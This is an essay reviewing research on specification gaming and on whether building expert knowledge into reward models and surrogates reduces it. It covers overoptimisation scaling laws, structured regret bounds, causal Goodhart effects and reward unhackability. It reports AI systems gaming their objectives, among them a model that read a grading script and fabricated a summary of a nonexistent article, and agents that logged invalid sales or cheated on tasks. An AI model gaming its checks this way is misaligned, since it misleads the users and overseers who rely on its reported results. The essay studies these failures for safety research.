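# Does building expert knowledge into learned models reduce specification gaming?

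## The question and the terms it needs

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a system's stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 examples, and the best known comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on this score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

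Anyone who has watched a race could have said what was missing from the score. One possible remedy is to write expert knowledge into the system and leave less for it to learn from data. Whether this closes loopholes or only moves them is an open question, and discussing it requires a few terms.

The true objective is what the designers want. They can seldom measure it in full, so they optimise a proxy, a score that they can compute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score the proxy gap. In that paper's account, gaming happens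 when training shifts a system towards outputs that raise the proxy score and lower the true value.

Training changes the policy, which is the rule or model that chooses actions or outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. For tasks with no ready-made score, developers train a reward model to predict how good an output is, usually using people's choices between pairs of outputs as training data. Optimisation pressure is how hard any of these processes pushes the proxy upwards. A proxy that works well under light pressure may fail under heavy pressure, which is the point of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

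### How common gaming is now

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model must answer a batch of tasks, but one task file is empty, and a script checks little more than whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. Every frontier model they tested gamed some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least.

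They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model trained with reinforcement learning gamed more, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the training tasks including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the rise may have occurred because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the harder tasks to exploit anything.

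Those models are now old. The security startup Gray Swan has since published rates for newer agents across 25 scenarios, and they vary widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used different tasks, so its figures cannot be compared with the earlier study's to show a trend. Even the low rates matter. Gray Swan's target, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is very close to 0% because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

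How often models game specifications has no simple relationship to their capability. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as models grew more capable, and it pointed to differences in training. Rogero cites conflicting results from other work. In two coding studies, more capable models generally gamed more, although GPT models were the exception in one and Claude models in the other. In a third study, more capable models gamed less. If training matters as much as AISI's results suggest, design choices could affect how much models game.

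### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring Goodhart's law for reward models is expensive because each measurement needs many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, whose scores were treated as the truth. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell.

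They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score then followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling, and
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

Here α governs how fast true quality improves at first, and β governs how soon that improvement stops. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). At d = α/β, true quality is back where it started, but the proxy score is far higher. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized against further before true quality fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

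Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to distribution shift, the difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets once something is optimising against it. Random error in the proxy would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly on noise, and if the two have equal variance, on average half of each point gained on the proxy is a gain in true quality. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls.

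Their example is answer length. Length is a feature, meaning a measured attribute of a state or an output, like speed or distance to a target. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any in the data, where the pattern no longer holds. Length may also correlate with quality without causing it, if informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then add words without adding information. A feature that correlates with the true objective in the training data but does not contribute to it is a spurious feature.

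The scaling laws don't cover a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which the researchers thought their models were too weak to attempt. A model that reads the grading script and fabricates an answer to fit it comes close to doing this.

More data postpones the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also analysed a simplified case in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true value. There, the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. In the experiment, the best gold score achieved with the smallest proxy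 followed √(log M) very closely (R² of 0.992), but plain log M fit almost as well (0.990), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the square-root law holds, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The analysis assumes that comparisons are the only source of knowledge about rewards. A designer's prior knowledge would add to what the comparisons provide, and is worth having because extra comparisons help so little.

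### Why held-out accuracy is the wrong test

Developers usually check a learned predictor on held-out data, cases from the same source that they kept out of training. For a reward model, this means counting how often it ranks two outputs as people ranked them. A high count shows that the model has learned the pattern in that data, but it shows little about outputs unlike any in the data, which optimisation tends to produce. If the longer answer were the better one in every held-out pair, a reward model that equated length with quality would rank every pair correctly.

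*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on public benchmarks can mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different outcomes.

Accuracy still has some value. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark, on which models score about 20 points lower than on its predecessor, and reported that scores on it correlate highly with performance in later use. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well. But they varied only model size and the amount of data, so their result does not settle whether reward models with and without built-in expert knowledge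 would be equally robust at equal error, which is the comparison at issue here.

Resistance to gaming is measured by how well a policy does on the true objective after being optimised hard against the proxy. This test is demanding because it needs a measure of the true objective that training never uses. It also needs enough optimisation to push the policy past the point where true performance peaks under a fragile proxy, since a sound proxy can look the same until then. Outside simulations, the measure of the true objective usually comes from people, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends judging the final system by held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts as well as by its reward-model score.

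### Where expert knowledge can enter

For decades, building knowledge into a learning system often meant feature engineering, in which an expert decides which measured attributes the learner will see. Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher, recalls in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* that early computer vision searched images for edges or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small distinctive patches. The learner worked from these features instead of the raw pixels.

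Inductive bias, a broader idea, is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. Every learner has one, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and the learner has to pick among them. Modern vision networks have dropped hand-designed features but kept convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. This builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right, and the network learns the rest from data.

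Expert-derived structure is any restriction on a learned system that comes from domain knowledge rather than the training data. It can enter in four places, which hypothetical fixes to the boat race will illustrate.

The designers could restrict the reward's inputs to progress along the course and finishing time, so that the targets don't affect it. They could instead fix the reward's mathematical form. For instance, a monotone model's score never falls when a chosen input rises or is added, so a reward that is monotone in progress would never penalise a boat for getting further. Engineers face the same choice of form when they look for a good molecule or chip layout using a surrogate model, a learned predictor of a design's quality that replaces real tests during the search.

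Another approach is to limit the agent's actions without changing the score. If the designers walled off the lagoon, the score would still be faulty, but the boat could no longer exploit that particular fault. Finally, the designers could check the result against written rules. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output meets a requirement, such as crossing the finish line. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, which might add points for finishing and deduct points for each collision.

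Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computation through search and learning have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, then reaches a plateau and gets in the way. The essay is about performance and does not discuss specification gaming. Chess and Go are also unusual because the score is very nearly the true objective, so a program that finds a strange way to checkmate its opponent has still won. The essay therefore gives reason to expect a heavily structured system to be weaker in the long run, but not to expect it to be easier or harder to exploit.

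### Two expectations about structure

The hopeful view is that structure removes loopholes. A flexible reward model can give high scores to outputs that nobody foresaw. In 2016, Clark and Amodei of OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, human feedback or similar games as remedies for the circling boat, but cautioned that a reward computed by a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no sensible goal. A reward with three well-chosen inputs and a simple form leaves much less room for such regions. If answer length is not among the inputs and none of them stands in for it, padding an answer does not raise its score. An expert can also read a short formula and object to it, which is harder to do with a model that has a billion parameters.

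The sceptical view is that structure is one more specification that designers can get wrong. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. They describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, a feature an expert might sensibly choose, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget a condition like these and leave a loophole.

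They read the boat race in the same way. The targets along the course acted as a shaping reward, given for steps towards the goal, and the boat exploited it. Rewarding forward progress might do no better, because a boat could collect the reward by moving back and forth unless reversing were penalized. Theory offers no easy guarantee either, since the known formal condition for a proxy that cannot be gamed is very restrictive, as Aouad and colleagues note.

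Both views can be right about the same system at different levels of optimisation pressure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one would end up closer to what the designer intended. A restriction that held against a weaker optimiser may therefore fail against a stronger one.

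## Formal reasons why structure should limit exploitation

Two formal arguments suggest that structure could remove loopholes. First, a predictor can be badly wrong where it has little training data, and the right structure leaves fewer such places for an optimiser to find. Second, a feature may stop tracking the true objective once an optimiser acts on it, and an expert who knows why the two are related can judge whether the relationship will hold. Both arguments depend on the expert being right, the first about the structure and the second about why the feature tracks the objective.

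### How an error escapes testing

The coverage argument is clearest in offline optimisation. An engineer trains a surrogate model on a fixed collection of past designs and their measured quality, then searches for the design that the model scores highest, without running any new tests.

Suppose each design has 10 settings with 4 options each, which makes 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible designs. Suppose also that a surrogate scores every design correctly except for one poor design, which it overrates by one point, enough to rank it first. The surrogate's root-mean-square error over all designs is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A test on a thousand randomly chosen designs would almost certainly find no error, but a thorough search for the highest score would return the overrated design.

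Real surrogates have many such errors. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, a model with no structure, which matches the observed designs and gives every other design a random value. Maximising this model exploits its errors by selecting whichever unseen design happened to get the highest value. The engineer could instead give every unseen design a value of minus infinity, but then the search could only return the best design already in the data.

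Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call a failure extremal Goodhart when selecting for the proxy itself causes the distribution shift. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates extremal Goodhart to the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the change often comes with little or no notice.

Good average accuracy does not prevent this, even in problems that are easy to solve with full information. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three classes of functions that a learner can predict from a reasonable number of samples, and that a standard algorithm can optimise efficiently when it has access to the function itself. However, no algorithm can reliably find a good solution from samples alone. One class consists of convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms)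 whose values lie between 0 and 1. Every algorithm that tries to minimise these functions from samples will miss the minimum by almost half of that range on some of them. A learner can predict most of the function from the samples, but not the few details that locate the optimum.

Convexity strongly restricts a function's form, so this result also shows that not every restriction helps. Qian and colleagues prove that, for several standard algorithms, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the optimiser will take. One can therefore judge a proposed structure by whether it makes the model accurate where the search will go, and not only where the data already are.

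### Splitting a function into small groups

Kuba and colleagues study a structure that can do this. It starts from something an expert may well know, namely which settings of a design affect each other's value. Write f(x) for the true quality of design x. Two sets of variables, A and B, are functionally independent given the remaining variables if

- f(x) = g(x without B) + h(x without A)

for some functions g and h. Once the remaining variables have fixed values, an engineer can choose the best A without knowing B. For a smooth function, the condition amounts to ∂²f/∂A∂B = 0 everywhere, so the effect of changing A never depends on B. The function −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 2)² passes this test, and x₁x₂ fails it. The condition is about f and not about the data. Two settings may have risen and fallen together in every past design and still contribute separately to quality.

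A functional graphical model is a drawing of these relations. It has a dot for each variable and a line between any two that are not functionally independent given all the rest. Each group of variables is a clique, meaning a set of dots in which every pair has a line, and only cliques that do not sit inside a bigger one count. Under a mild technical condition, f then splits into a sum over the groups:

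- f(x) = Σ f_C(x_C)

where x_C stands for the variables in group C. In one illustration, seven variables form three overlapping groups of three, so a function of seven variables becomes a sum of three functions of three variables each. The proof rescales exp f(x) into a probability distribution. Functional independence then becomes ordinary conditional independence, and a classic result, the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, splits the distribution into a product over the groups. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum.

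If an expert knows that the 10 settings in the earlier example interact only within three groups of three, with the last setting on its own, the surrogate can use four small tables instead of one table of 1,048,576 values. The four tables have 64 + 64 + 64 + 4 = 196 entries. If one entry in a 64-entry table is one point too high, the error affects every design that shares those three settings, which is one design in 64. An error can therefore no longer be confined to a single design that only an optimiser would find. The root-mean-square error is 0.125, compared with 0.001 for the same mistake in the full table, and the error appears in about 16 of a thousand test designs.

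### Two bounds on regret

Regret is the difference in true quality between the best choice available and the one that the search returns. Let p(x) be how often design x occurs in the data and q(x) how often a search might choose it. Let n be the number of designs in the data, N the number of candidate functions from which the learner picks its surrogate, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Up to a constant, regret is at most

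- without structure: max q(x)/p(x) × √(log(N/δ)/n)
- with structure: √(1/(1 − σ)) × max q(x_C)/p(x_C) × √(k Σ log(N_C/δ)/n)

In the structured bound, k is the number of groups, N_C is the number of candidate functions for group C, and σ limits how strongly the groups correlate in the data.

The coverage factor, the ratio of q to p, measures how much more an error on a design counts in the search than it did in training. With uniform data, each of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 designs has probability 1/4^10, and a search may put all its weight on one of them, so the factor without structure can reach 4^10. With groups of three settings, the data only need to cover the combinations within each group, so the factor is at most 4^3 = 64. This bound depends on the size of the largest group, not on the total number of settings.

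A thousand random designs have about one chance in a thousand of including the best design, but they almost certainly include the best setting of every group, and a structured search can combine those settings. The regret bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so the data needed for a given guarantee grow with the square of the coverage factor. Reducing that factor from 1,048,576 to 64 therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about 268 million. These bounds are upper limits, and an unstructured search may do much better in practice. In some cases, though, it may fail even with infinite data. Kuba and colleagues give the example of −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 2)² with data in which the two variables are correlated. The data cover x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 separately but not the best design, which combines them. A structured learner can still find that design.

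The terms under the square roots measure statistical complexity, or how many candidate functions the data must rule out. Splitting f into groups also reduces this complexity, as earlier work on additive models had shown. Kuba and colleagues stress that this reduction would not be enough by itself, because the coverage factor could still grow exponentially with the number of settings. *Engression* (2023) describes a related result by Dong and Ma, who studied how additive functions extrapolate to new combinations of variables when each variable's individual distribution barely changes.

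The split loosens the bound through the correlation term, which doubles the bound at σ = 0.75, multiplies it by ten at σ = 0.99, and leaves no guarantee at σ = 1. If two groups always vary together, the data cannot show which of them is responsible for the outcome. A reward model has the same problem when every informative answer in its training data is also long.

Most recent offline methods rely instead on pessimism, penalising designs that lie far from the data. Limits on KL divergence play a similar role in training language models. With pessimism, the bound depends only on how well the data cover the best design, rather than on every design that a search might choose. In the uniform example, the factor is still 1,048,576 without groups and at most 64 with them, because the data cover every design equally thinly. Pessimism limits exploitation by keeping the search near the data, while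 structure offers some protection when the search moves further away.

That protection depends on the right groups. If two settings interact and the expert has put them in separate groups, no sum over those groups can equal f. Kuba and colleagues treat a correct form as a standard assumption and say that the theorem can tolerate some error in it. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this error arises easily. A modeller drops higher-order terms because they look small in the observed data, and selection then moves towards designs where those terms matter.

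### Tests on functions with known structure

Kuba and colleagues tested the theory on functions they had built. In the simplest test, each variable was 0 or 1 and quality was x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_dx₁, so only neighbours interacted. As the number of variables increased, the regret from picking the best design in the data grew steeply, but a method given the groups of interacting variables still had almost no regret.

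That baseline is weak. For a more demanding comparison, they trained two neural networks on the same kind of data, restricting one to a sum over the known groups. They then used gradient ascent (repeated small changes that raise the predicted score) to find designs that each network scored highly. The designs found with the structured network had much higher true quality.

The researchers then hid the structure by giving the learner only a scrambled version of the variables. A design's quality depended on overlapping groups of three of the original variables. The method first learned a new representation of the designs with roughly normal, uncorrelated variables. To test whether two of these new variables interacted, it averaged the product of both variables and the design's quality over the data, and treated an average near zero as no interaction. On problems with 11, 21, 31 and 41 variables,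 this method found better designs than the alternatives, including conservative objective models, a leading pessimistic method, and its lead widened as the number of variables grew. Two simpler methods, one of them plain gradient ascent, soon produced designs that could not exist. The findings held when the data came from a mixture of two normal distributions.

All these functions had this structure, so the experiments measure how much it helps when it is present. In the hardest tests, the groups came from data rather than from an expert. The theorem applies in both cases, but the experiments do not show whether experts pick groups well. Real molecules, proteins and chips are also a harder test than functions designed to split into groups.

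### When acting on a correlation breaks it

In this theory, the variables determine quality and the search sets them directly. A reward model for written answers may instead respond to spurious features such as length. Covering more combinations of these features in the training data does not solve the problem, because even data with many long and short answers show only how length and quality are related when nobody is padding.

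Economists met this problem in the 1970s. Large statistical models of the economy forecast well from one quarter to the next, and governments also used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models' success at forecasting was no evidence that they could predict those effects. Their equations summarised how people behaved under existing policy, but people act partly on what they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour.

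His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up, so they produce a little more. In logarithms, total output is

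- normal output + θβ × (actual prices − expected prices)

where β reflects how readily sellers shift production over time, and θ is the share of a price surprise that they attribute to their own market. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent for years. Sellers expect 2 percent, so years of 4 percent inflation are years of high output, and an economist looking at the data finds a stable relationship that is useful for forecasting. If the government then holds inflation at 4 percent to raise output, sellers come to expect 4 percent, the surprise disappears, and output returns to normal.

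The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of investment tax credits as if firms expected each credit to last forever, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon will hurry to use it. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year would have an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate.

Lucas proposed modelling how behaviour depends on policy. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) describes this remedy as building models on "deep parameters" (tastes, technology and resource limits), which a policy should leave unchanged. This is a proposal for expert-derived structure, since theory supplies the form of the model and data supply the numbers. The post's author thinks models built this way are open to Lucas's own criticism.

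Goodhart's law comes from the same period and the same subject. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant separate out the causal form of this collapse, in which intervening on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal. They distinguish three cases:

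- **Shared cause.** Two test scores correlate because both depend on general test-taking skill. A teacher who drills that skill raises both scores, but afterwards one score is a poorer guide to the other.
- **Intermediary.** The goal affects the proxy through some third thing, and the intervention sets that thing directly. If knowledge makes writers sound confident and confidence earns high ratings, training for confidence raises ratings without adding knowledge.
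- **Metric manipulation.** The intervention changes the proxy and nothing else, as when a teacher alters the grades.

More data of the same kind would not help with any of these, because the correlation in the data was real. In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi similarly conclude from a formal analysis that a learner that ignores the causal structure behind its data can end up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal.

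A small experiment shows a learning algorithm making the mistake. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ashton simulated a dog that must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. Air pressure determines the coming weather, and a barometer in the house measures the pressure with 90 percent accuracy. The barometer also has a button that sets its reading to high. Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. When the pressure was hidden, DQN, which learns from a stored pool of past experience, learned in every run to press the button if the reading was low and then go out without a coat. It earned an average reward of 2.05. The other algorithm, A2C, learns only from its current policy. In all ten runs it found the best strategy, which was to wait for a genuine high reading, and it earned an average of 4.15.

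When Ashton added pressure to DQN's inputs, DQN stopped pressing the button and averaged 5.39. An expert who knew that pressure drives the weather could have made that change in advance. Ashton suspects that DQN failed because its stored experience mixed genuine readings with readings that followed a button press, and suggests that adding past actions to the inputs might also solve the problem. That would give the learner more information instead of restricting it.

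### Gaming, improvement and the direction of the arrow

Strategic classification studies decision rules when the people being judged change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. When applicants find out, they contribute more. The company gets better engineers if contributing builds skill, but if skilled people merely happen to contribute more, it gets the same engineers with longer records. Data on past applicants could look the same in both cases.

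Their definition makes the difference precise. Let Y be the quality that the company cares about. The improvement from a rule f is

- I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

A rule with positive I(f) encourages improvement, and any other rule encourages gaming. Earlier work on strategic classification mostly assumed that changing people's features never changes their true outcomes, which would make every response gaming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption, so its learning algorithm has to anticipate changes in both features and outcomes.

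The definition suggests scoring only the features that cause quality, Y. This is nearly right, because changing any other feature cannot raise Y, but Miller and colleagues show that the costs of changing features also matter. In their counterexample, X causes Y and Y causes Z. X could be studying, Y knowledge and Z a test result. The rule scores only Z, which has no effect on Y. People can change X, Z or both, and the improvement in Y is exactly −c, where c is negative if changing X and Z together costs less than changing Z alone. A rule that scores only test results therefore still makes people study if studying makes a good result easier to get than cheating does.

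The same reasoning applies if we replace the applicant with a policy in training and the company's rule with a reward model. The applicant's cost corresponds to how hard it is for training to produce a given change. Adding words to an answer is presumably much easier for a language model than knowing more about the subject, so length would be a poor feature on both counts.

Miller and colleagues prove that any method for learning from data which rules encourage improvement, without an expert, would also have to determine which variables cause which, and observational data generally cannot settle that. Suppose a procedure takes any dataset and any set of costs, and returns either a rule that encourages improvement or the answer that none exists. To find the causal direction between two directly linked variables, one can treat the first as the quality to be improved and set the costs so that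 people can change only the second. If the second variable is the cause, the procedure finds a rule, assuming that some change to a cause can always improve its effect. If it is the effect, changing it cannot improve the first, so the procedure answers that no rule exists. Running the procedure once per link would therefore give the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

Miller and colleagues do not regard this as a barrier, because experiments and prior knowledge can both reveal causes. But an expert who supplies that knowledge has to identify the causes correctly. The mathematics shows that a score built on causes survives pressure that a score built on symptoms may not, but it does not show which features are causes, and observational data will usually fit more than one answer. An expert who reverses cause and effect will reward a symptom and may exclude a feature that would have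 encouraged real improvement. A monotone model requires the expert to know only the direction of a feature's effect, but it also guarantees less.

Some evidence suggests that experts struggle with this step. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected the features that plausibly cause the outcome in a series of prediction tasks, trained models on those features alone, and tested them on data from a different domain. Models that used every available feature were more accurate in every task, in both the original and the new domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relationship between several of the "causal" features and the outcome changed between domains, so the conditions for the causal argument did not hold.

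Neither paper tests gaming, because nobody in these tasks was changing features to get a better prediction. A symptom can remain a reliable predictor as long as nobody manipulates it. Still, if the reply is right, it gives some reason to doubt expert judgement, because careful researchers chose features that looked like stable causes and several of them were not stable.

Sometimes a feature has no single correct label. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) considers an observable feature with two hidden sources, only one of which affects the outcome. Open-source contributions could be such a feature, since an applicant may raise the same count by practising on hard problems or by submitting trivial edits. An expert who labels contributions a cause of skill is right about the practice but wrong about the edits.

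## Formal reasons why structure can fail

Structure limits exploitation only if the expert is right. An expert who includes only sensible terms in a reward can still get it wrong by leaving something out. Several formal results describe when an omission is safe, and the conditions are narrow.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

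- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no change of policy within the set can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. A change that raises one score and leaves the other the same is allowed. Two kinds of pair are always unhackable: equivalent rewards, which rank all policies identically, and pairs in which one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The remaining question is whether any other pair is unhackable.

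Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more rewarded room, and at most it stops cleaning the kitchen, which is worth no more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Roughly, the omitted details must together matter no more than any single detail the designer keeps. An expert who drops one minor term might reasonably hope to meet this condition.

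That hope depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under each reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy gives the first policy a higher score even though the second is better under the true reward, so the proxy is no longer unhackable.

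### Why linearity is so demanding

This happens in general because expected reward is linear. It can be written as

- J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the policy's visit count, or how often it takes that action in that state, with later visits usually counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward is a direction in that space. If two rewards point in different directions, some moves go up along one and down along the other. A set of policies with any volume has room for such a move.

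Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies containing an open subset (a region with volume, however small), two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one is trivial. The set of all stochastic policies contains such a region, as do the set of nearly deterministic policies and the set of nearly optimal ones. The result therefore applies even if training finds only nearly optimal policies. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds that the set of policies close to a given starting policy also contains such a region.

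According to the summary, this is surprising because ordinary functions can simplify one another safely. For example, replacing every negative number with zero removes the distinctions among negative numbers but never reverses the order of two numbers. A reward cannot remove some distinctions between policies in this way because it is linear, and a linear function cannot be flat over part of a region and sloped over the rest.

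The theorem does not establish how often the two rewards conflict. If the angle between them is θ degrees, a small random change of policy moves them in opposite directions with probability θ/180, or one in 18 when θ is 10. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same geometry to explain why true reward is less likely to fall during training when the angle is small, and to derive an early-stopping rule. A good but incomplete reward may therefore cause little trouble under light optimisation, even though it is hackable.

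### Three policies

A small example shows what changes when the set of policies is finite. In this example, the true reward is quality minus side effects, and the expert's proxy counts only quality.

| Policy | Quality (the proxy score) | Side effects | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If only policies A and C are available, the proxy ranks them correctly. An expert who tested it on these two would find no error, although C already has some side effects. If B is added, the proxy ranks it first, even though it is the worst of the three.

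Suppose the expert notices this and adds a penalty, making the proxy quality minus w times side effects. The correct weight is 1, but any w between 2/3 and 2 ranks the three policies correctly. At exactly 2/3, A and B tie, which makes the proxy unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for every finite set of policies. They did so by gradually changing the true reward towards one that conflicts with it and stopping at the first tie.

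Their theorem also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line, a small correction made in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026). If they do, as when A and C are the only policies, any other reward must rank the policies in the same order, reverse the order, or tie them all.

If the agent can choose at random among the three policies before it starts, any weight other than 1 fails on some pair of mixtures. With w = 0.8, for example, tossing a coin between B and C has a proxy score of 1.1, compared with 1 for A, but its true reward is only 0.75. A wide range of weights worked before only because there were just three policies to rank, and each additional policy can only narrow that range. In a summary, Skalse similarly cautions that the finite-case theorem is unlikely to help much in practice because it relies on making a tiny change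 to the true reward.

### Restricting the policies instead

The expert could instead leave the proxy alone and forbid any policy with side effects above 0.5, which rules out B. The proxy is still hackable, since a policy with quality 2.2 and side effects of 0.5 scores higher than one with quality 2 and no side effects, although its true reward is 1.7 and the other's is 2. But the cap limits the damage, which would otherwise have no limit. The proxy overstates the true reward of every permitted policy by between 0 and 0.5, so the policy with the highest score has a true reward at most 0.5 below that of the best permitted policy.

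Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that designers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. An expert who forgot about side effects when writing the reward may well forget them when writing the constraints. A cap on side effects is easier to specify in one respect, because the expert needs to know only what level is tolerable, not how much quality would make up for them.

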